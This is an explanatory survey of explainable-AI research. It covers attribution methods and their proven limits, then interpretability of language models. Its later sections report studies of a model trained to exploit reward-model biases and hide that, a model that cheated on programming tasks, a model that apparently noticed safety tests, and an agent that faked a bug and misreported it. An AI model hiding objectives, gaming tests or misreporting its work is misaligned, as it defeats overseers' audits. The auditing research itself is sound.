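Experimenters can test whether the content of an explanation matters by replacing it with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports doing this in ten cases. Doctors saw an AI's recommended insulin dose with randomly shuffled reasons, and were not told about the shuffling. If doctors in such a test were as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the mere presence of an explanation would be what persuaded them.

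Showing people the AI's suggestions later in their work may also help. Kraft and colleagues describe research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often followed mistaken suggestions unless the software forced them to stop and think. But six of the eight sleep professionals in Kraft and colleagues' study preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

### Telling people that AI was involved

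Transparency can lower trust when it consists only of disclosing that someone used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI in their work. This seems to conflict with the studies in which explanations raised trust.

In an experiment on explanations, all participants know that the advice comes from an AI, and some learn more about how it reached that advice. In an experiment on disclosure, some participants learn that an AI was used, and none learn how it works. The two kinds of experiment also concern different kinds of trust, because disclosure can affect trust in the person who used the AI rather than trust in the AI itself. For example, a student who hears that her professor used AI to grade her essay may think less of the professor without having a view on whether the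 software grades well.

Disclosure may still be right even if it lowers trust, since trust that depends on people not knowing about the AI is hard to defend. Most people in international surveys want companies to disclose their use of AI, which is consistent with thinking less of something after learning that AI was used. But a law requiring disclosure could make the public more wary, and pollsters might later mistake that wariness for fear of opacity.

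### Users and citizens

Participants in these experiments used a particular system to make a decision, whereas someone who tells a pollster that AI is bad for society may be thinking of a technology she never uses, or of what other people will do with it. Atf and Lewis defined trust only as confidence in a system's performance and predictability. By that definition, someone could trust AI completely and still want strict rules for it because it works well enough to take her job.

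The participants are also unusual. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, 95 per cent of them used AI at least once a week. In Navigator Research's October poll, the anxiety was concentrated among people who used it rarely or never, and an experiment on frequent users can't show how those people would respond to an explanation. They would probably hear on the news that researchers had learned something about how a model works, rather than see an explanation beside a piece of advice, and they would have no way to check the report.

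Kraft and colleagues had this problem when they tried to recruit sleep professionals. Many refused, mostly because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to make their expertise public. Those who refused never saw the explanations, so the explanations could not have changed their minds.

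## Proofs and tests of post-hoc explanation methods

Many of the explanations in those experiments were post-hoc, meaning that a separate program probed a finished model and picked out the facts, words or parts of an image that seemed to matter most. People's reactions to such an explanation can't show whether it is faithful to the model. Researchers have tested faithfulness by altering models' inputs and weights and checking whether the explanations change as they should. They have also proved that some methods cannot reliably answer the questions people ask of them.

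### LIME and saliency maps

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single answer from any model by imitating the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Suppose a program has judged a film review to be favourable. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words missing and runs the program on each. It gives each copy *z* a weight π(*z*), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then it looks for a simple model *g*, which adds up one number for each word still present, that comes as close as possible to the program's own scores *f*:

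$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The words with the largest numbers are the explanation. With a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

A simple sum can misrepresent how a program scores even a two-word text. Suppose the program gives the review "not bad" 0.8 out of 1, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. If LIME weighted these four versions equally, it would give "not" +0.3 and "bad" zero, although deleting "bad" from the review halves its score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind when a model is far from a simple sum even close to the input. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

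Saliency maps show which pixels of an image mattered to a network. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the network's score *S* changes when one input changes very slightly:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient gives the exact effect of tiny changes in an input but can miss the effect of larger ones. For example, the bank's unit with weights of 0.5 on income and −1 on debts outputs zero for an applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 3. A slight change in either input leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero, even though cutting the debts to 1 would raise the output to 1.

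Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. Among the many other variants, Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. GradCAM takes its gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

### SHAP and a debt that changes sign

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory that shares a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the team and the model's score as the winnings. An input's credit is the average change it makes to the score when it joins the inputs already known, taken over every order in which the inputs could join:

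$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a subset that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are known. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a reference group and averages the results.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income and debt, and a higher score is better. An applicant gets 75. The bank could compare her with everyone who applied, or only with the people it accepted. These invented figures show the score under each comparison:

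| Inputs known | Everyone who applied | People the bank accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 65 |
| Income alone | 60 | 85 |
| Debt alone | 35 | 60 |
| Both | 75 | 75 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each credit is the average of two differences. Against everyone who applied, the credits are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-40)+(75-35)\big] = 30, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(35-40)+(75-60)\big] = 5$$

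Against the people the bank accepted, they are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(85-65)+(75-60)\big] = 17.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-65)+(75-85)\big] = -7.5$$

The applicant's debt counts in her favor in the first explanation and against her in the second, even though the model and her score are the same. Both calculations are correct, so a bank could choose the comparison that made it look generous or strict.

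Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula combines three attractive properties. The credits add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference average (here 35 or 10). A missing input gets no credit. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's credit doesn't fall. But the proof takes the figures in a single column of the table as given, so it doesn't show which column the bank should use.

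The explanation also depends on how the software fills the gaps. Ideally it would use values that are plausible given the applicant's known details, but a common shortcut treats the inputs as unrelated. The model may then score a combination such as a surgeon's salary and a teenager's age, and that score affects the explanation for a real applicant.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her what would have. In their example, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. Software finds such statements by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision. Anyone who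 can run the model can check the statement by entering the new income and seeing whether the decision changes.

A counterfactual explanation that reports the smallest change needed to reverse a decision requires a way to compare changes in different inputs. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different inputs rarely share a natural scale. Suppose a rejected applicant could get a loan either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £6,000 less. In pounds, the change in debt is smaller. But if incomes typically vary by £20,000 between applicants and debts by £4,000, the income change is 0.75 of a typical difference and the debt change is 1.5, so the income change is smaller. The software's designer chooses the scale, and that choice determines which change the applicant is advised to make.

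Several counterfactuals can also tie for closest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures distance by the number of inputs that change and proposes listing every tied counterfactual, joined by "or". That is more honest than picking one arbitrarily, though the list could be long. Wachter and colleagues likewise thought that several varied counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one. Their definition also holds all other inputs constant, but in practice changing one input may change others. For example, someone who raises her income by taking a better-paid job has also just changed employer, which the model may count against her.

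### Random weights and conflicting explanations

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, barely did. They still showed a neat outline of a bird when every weight was random and the network could no longer recognise anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

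With Integrated Gradients, the bird also remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers. But the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone judging the map by eye would probably have missed this change.

Later work qualifies the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified gave different explanations when the model's weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful on some tasks.

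Passing the randomisation test proves even less, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show which parts of an image the model uses, but the test cannot establish that.

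Engineers who try several explanation methods on the same model often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often encountered such conflicts. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS, the American sentencing tool, would rate the person as high-risk. For several defendants, the rankings of these facts were negatively correlated in 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly,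 with a correlation of 0.90, but for single pixels the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method was 0.001.

Some of these measures overstate how well the methods agree. One is the share of the top five facts that two explanations have in common. With only seven facts to choose from, two random selections of five would overlap by 71 per cent on average, so a score of 0.7 would be little evidence of real agreement.

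Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in the applicant's income, while a Shapley value measures the effect of her income compared with other people's. But the users in Krishna and colleagues' survey seldom chose between methods on this basis. In 86 per cent of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

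*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation. Research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown that model owners can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the gap between the score and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get alone.

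The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness then leaves no choice about the credit:

$$\phi = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the reference group}$$

Two models that use only income could both give an applicant a score of 60 and average 50 over the reference group. Income would then get a credit of +10 in each, even if a small pay rise would increase her score in one model and reduce it in the other. The credit measures the difference between her score and the group's average, so it can't be used to predict what a pay rise would do.

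The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone uses the credits to decide whether more income would help. Let *a* be her success rate on the hardest models where it would help, and *b* her success rate on the hardest models where it would hurt. Then

$$a + b \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives a half for each, which also adds up to 1. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to behave in any way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, which includes ordinary neural networks. It also requires the reference group to include people unlike her. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be a weighted sum of its inputs, as in linear regression, which SHAP describes correctly.

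This worst-case result covers every possible network, but training might tend to produce networks on which attribution works. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output depended much on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the tests concerned single pixels, which few users of an image model need to know about.

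The mistake can matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the entry criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results, which such a value does not guarantee.

They recommend a simpler approach, which is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the input, *n* random trials within a distance *δ* will detect an effect of size *ε* with a probability of at least

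$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

When *L* is 1, five trials have a 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. The number of trials needed rises steeply if several inputs may matter only in combination. With ten such inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000. But the loan applicant who wants to know about her debt needs only a few trials, and the answer won't depend on a reference group.

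### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can read from the start, rather than post-hoc explanations of opaque ones, for decisions about bail, credit or health. An explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user doesn't know which cases those are.

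An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers while being wrong about how the model reaches them. ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. That is a fair objection to ProPublica's explanation, but it doesn't affect ProPublica's finding that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, because errors can be counted without knowing how the tool works.

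Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate there as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks enter 1 per cent of the facts wrongly, the share of forms with at least one error is

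$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73 \text{ per cent}$$

The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand.

Rudin's other evidence is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. She reports that readable models predicted defaults just as well as black boxes, and one that she helped build won a prize. That model added up separate effects, much as the SCHUFA points table does. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

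Rudin suspects that a limited set of data often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. This is plausible when the inputs are a few meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. There is much less reason to expect a simple substitute for a language model, whose inputs are pieces of words that depend on all the others for their meaning. If only very large networks can do the job, every model of similar accuracy may be too complex for a person to understand.

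Rudin also has an example that doesn't use tabular data. She and her colleagues built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a blue jay. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. However, the networks also learn their measure of similarity in training, so a person can see which head was matched but not why the two scored as similar. It is also unclear what the stored examples would be for a model that writes essays.

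### Looking for faults

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these criticisms and still find it useful, because even a partial explanation can help an engineer find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94 per cent of its test posts right. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and rarely appeared outside the atheism group. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the program was right only 57 per cent of the time. People with no training in machine learning then removed the words that looked irrelevant, and the retrained programs did better on the websites.

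In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to call almost any animal on snow a wolf. At first, 10 of 27 students trusted it, but only 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations. Some might have noticed the snow anyway, because they were looking at the same ten pictures again. But the explanations probably helped, since the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

Even Rudin accepts part of this defence. She describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine on X-ray images. She writes that someone would have noticed this with a readable model "or even an explainable model".

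An explanation that suggests a fault doesn't have to be reliable, because an engineer can check it. If LIME highlights the snow, she can paint the snow out and run the model again. An explanation that reveals no fault is much less useful. If SHAP assigns the snow no importance, the model may still depend on it, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies. Attribution can therefore help an engineer find a fault but can't assure a regulator or a patient that there isn't one. Some faults also look obvious only to people who already know about them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw heat maps from deliberately biased models did little better than those who saw no heat maps.

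### Attribution and large language models

Attribution is still common for models that classify or predict, and the charts that Truss and colleagues showed people in 2026 included this kind of explanation. Large language models raise further problems. A bank's model produces one score, while a chatbot that writes an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) computes a new set of probabilities for each token. Each attribution explains one of those probabilities, so a full account would be far longer than the answer.

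The number of inputs is a problem as well. The Shapley formula covers every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and a prompt of 300 words has

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

The software must therefore estimate the credits from a tiny sample, or treat whole passages as single inputs. It also needs a rule for how to treat a missing word. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Deleting half the words leaves a text that nobody would write, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model treats normal text.

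None of the three main tests used a large language model. Krishna and colleagues came closest, with a small network of an older type that sorted news sentences into four topics. Among the 11 most important words in each explanation, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth in the same position, and the methods disagreed more than they had on tabular data. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete inputs with many possible values, and it doesn't require the network to be small. These are reasons to expect SHAP to be no more reliable on a language model than elsewhere, though only tests on such models could settle the question.

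Counterfactuals are easier to apply to chatbots, since anyone can reword a prompt and see whether the answer changes. But chatbots usually generate each piece of text partly at random, so a single comparison is weak evidence. A user who wants to know whether mentioning her age affected the advice would have to run the prompt many times with and without it.

Even a perfect list of the words that mattered would not explain how a model computed its output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches use only a model's outputs, so they would give the same explanation for the network that learned clock arithmetic as for a program that did the sums by the ordinary method. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to discover the difference.

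## Laboratory studies of what happens inside language models

The network that learned clock arithmetic was small and performed only one task. A language model handles many subjects, such as rugby, tax law and French grammar, so researchers must first work out which parts of its activity represent what. Single neurons are a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that neuroscientists found the same in the brain.

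### Three concepts in two numbers

The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept a neuron of its own. Suppose a tiny network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts, and records each concept as a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

$$\text{rugby} = (1,\;0), \quad \text{taxes} = (-0.5,\;0.87), \quad \text{rain} = (-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

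To measure how strongly rugby is present, a later layer multiplies the two recorded numbers by rugby's two numbers and adds the results. For a text about rugby alone, this sum is 1, and the corresponding sums for taxes and rain are −0.5. If the layer turns negative sums into zero, as the unit in the bank's network did, only rugby remains. A text about rugby and taxes gives 0.5 for each and zero for rain, which identifies the right concepts but understates their strength. A text about all three is recorded as (0, 0), so the information about them is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few of the concepts occur together. This is usually the case, because most passages concern a tiny share of the things a model can represent.

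The first number alone has no sensible label, because it rises for rugby and falls for both taxes and rain. The network represents each concept as a direction across both numbers. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the model's activity *x* at some layer, gives each of a large number of candidate features a strength *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that sets the strengths, to make this total as small as possible:

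$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as the autoencoder uses more features or stronger ones. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, the activity (1, 0) could be described as one part rugby, or as two parts rugby plus one part each of taxes and rain, since taxes and rain together cancel one part of rugby. Both descriptions reproduce the activity exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

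The penalty also makes the autoencoder record features as weaker than they are. If rugby is the only active feature, the squared error plus the penalty is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder records rugby at 0.9 instead of 1. With λ at 2 or more, it doesn't record rugby at all.

Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and the label can easily be wrong. Addition is one of the few subjects in which they can check a feature against every possible case. When researchers at Anthropic did so, they found that a feature they had taken to stand for sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

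### Probes and interventions

With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept first. To detect harmful intent, for instance, she could collect a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, record the model's activity on each, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the activity *x*, and *p* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training and running a probe takes little compute, but a probe only detects what researchers thought to look for. The training examples also need to be chosen carefully, because if all the harmful requests are rude, the probe may measure rudeness instead. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

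Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's output by weakening or strengthening it at a chosen layer while the model processes a text, then letting the remaining layers run as usual. If the model stops writing about rugby when they suppress the rugby feature, and starts when they strengthen it in a text about something else, the feature affects what the model writes. A large change can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so an effect that needs a large change is weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

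### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training.

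A sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to showing how one feature leads to another, because it describes the activity at only one point in the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that its features usually combine a very large number of neurons, which makes the circuits connecting them too large to follow. They explored transcoders instead. A transcoder takes a layer's input and produces that layer's output using only a few active features, so it imitates the layer's calculation rather than copying the result. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features that covers all the model's layers, and used it to build a "replacement model" that they could interpret more easily than the original.

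They then drew a graph of how the replacement model arrived at "Austin". Each point was a feature, and each line showed how much one feature contributed to another. They removed the points and lines that hardly mattered and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that made the model name a capital city. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features activated features that favoured "Austin". The Dallas features also had some direct influence on "Austin", so the model seemed to combine the two-step route with a shortcut.

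These findings described only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the same features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they put those in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

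The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Some of the agreement inside the network is weaker evidence, because their method of making changes guarantees that features in the earlier layers respond as the graph predicts, so they gave the most weight to changes in the model's output. Swapping in places that aren't American states required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

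Other graphs showed that the model sometimes planned a rhyme before writing the line, even though language models produce text one piece at a time. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they studied.

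Researchers also traced one cause of false answers. In conversations with users, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model credited a researcher with a well-known paper by other people, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't name a paper he had written.

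### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers write that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is their judgment of their own work on a single small model.

The replacement model imitates the layers that process each word, but not the attention layers, which move information between words. Instead, it copies the attention pattern from the original model. The Dallas graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why it was moved there. The replacement also never matches the original exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference.

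Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. The researchers gave the model twelve prompts that it completed with the word "during". They expected to find one feature that produced the word in all of them, but each feature was active for only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced even narrower features. Researchers can make the diagram readable by grouping such features by hand, but their choices then partly determine what it shows.

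A replacement model can even give the right output by the wrong route. In toy networks whose workings the experimenters already knew, transcoders of this kind sometimes replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, an error that the sparsity penalty made more likely. This makes a model appear to take more shortcuts than it does. The two-step route from Dallas to Austin is therefore probably real, but the shortcut beside it could partly be a product of the method.

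Finally, the work is slow. Lindsey and colleagues usually need one to two hours to understand a readable graph, and each graph explains the choice of a single piece of text. At that rate, explaining a 200-piece answer would take 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten working weeks. Many of those pieces would not be interesting enough to need a graph, but someone would have to decide which ones. Outsiders can check the method, and according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended it.

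### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody can check a graph against the true circuit of a commercial language model, but researchers can plant something in a model and see whether other people find it. During training, developers often score a chatbot's answers with another program, called a reward model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot on the claim that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so.

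Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. The others had its weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective. Access to more than the model's answers clearly helped. But a team that can read the training data may find the objective there, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability added.

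Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in the same model. They expected the features for reward-model biases to become active only when a bias was relevant, for example in a request for a recipe, but the features were active in every conversation formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant character. Auditors could therefore look for features that are active in every such conversation, without having to guess which request would bring out the bad behaviour.

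### Reading unspoken words

The most ambitious study of 2026 uses neither an autoencoder nor a transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change in a model's activity *h* at layer ℓ would change the activity at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

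$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

The researchers multiply any activity at that layer by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last layer into words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over a thousand prompts is necessary because an activity's effect on a single prompt depends on what the model is doing at the time, and the average largely cancels out these prompt-specific effects. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix.

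The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence, but in several of its middle layers the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". To test whether what the lens showed affected the model's answers, they asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

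Only a small part of the model's activity works this way. Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for various concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest, and the readable part typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. When they swapped this part for the same part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Equally large swaps of the rest had this effect in only 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the lens picks up the activity that matters when a model reports a concept, though it leaves most of the activity unread.

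The "global workspace" of the title comes from a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, to comment on the study, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens can be useful to an auditor whether or not the comparison with brains is accurate.

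Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the planted objective. At the start of an answer, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and an older, simpler lens showed neither word for the model with the objective. The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer an ordinary request for a program that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

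These audits were easier than a real one, because the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The words may also reflect what a model has read rather than what it will do. In the cheating model, the words were already common after training on documents about cheating, before the model had practised cheating on any task. And an objective that developers plant may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident.

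In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the activity behind those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the test had not revealed. This matters for London's argument that good results can justify trust without an explanation, because testers can use the method to check whether the results depend on the model detecting the test.

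Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to change behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, then tested it without asking for such reflection. In one test, an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. When the researchers suppressed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25, so the improvement evidently depended on those directions. In a second test, suppressing such directions reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

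The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text, and it lists them without showing how the model connects them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear, for example, but not the relations between them. Some lists make no sense, and in roughly the first third of a model's layers they are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that models do well-practised tasks without the activity the lens reads. A model that had deceived people often enough in training might therefore do so without any telltale words appearing in the lens's output. The researchers recommend the lens for flagging suspicious transcripts but don't claim it is enough to monitor a model.

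### Negative results

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, after simple probes did better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect, while an autoencoder works only if it happens to have learned a suitable feature. But developers who monitor a chatbot usually know what they want to detect, so the result is a good reason to use probes for that job. It is weaker evidence about how useful autoencoders are for finding problems that nobody has thought of.

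Other results cast doubt on the features themselves. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic scoring method rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on patterns in its input, so a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" may show only that the word was in the text. Like the saliency maps that still outlined a bird in a random network, a plausible feature is not evidence that a method has found something the model learned. Interventions such as the California swap are better evidence, because they could not change a random network's output in a sensible way.

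Circuits have a similar problem, since a circuit that reproduces a model's answers may be only one of many that would. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, and found that many different circuits could produce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can search a commercial model this thoroughly, so it is unknown how many other circuits would give the same answers as the Dallas circuit.

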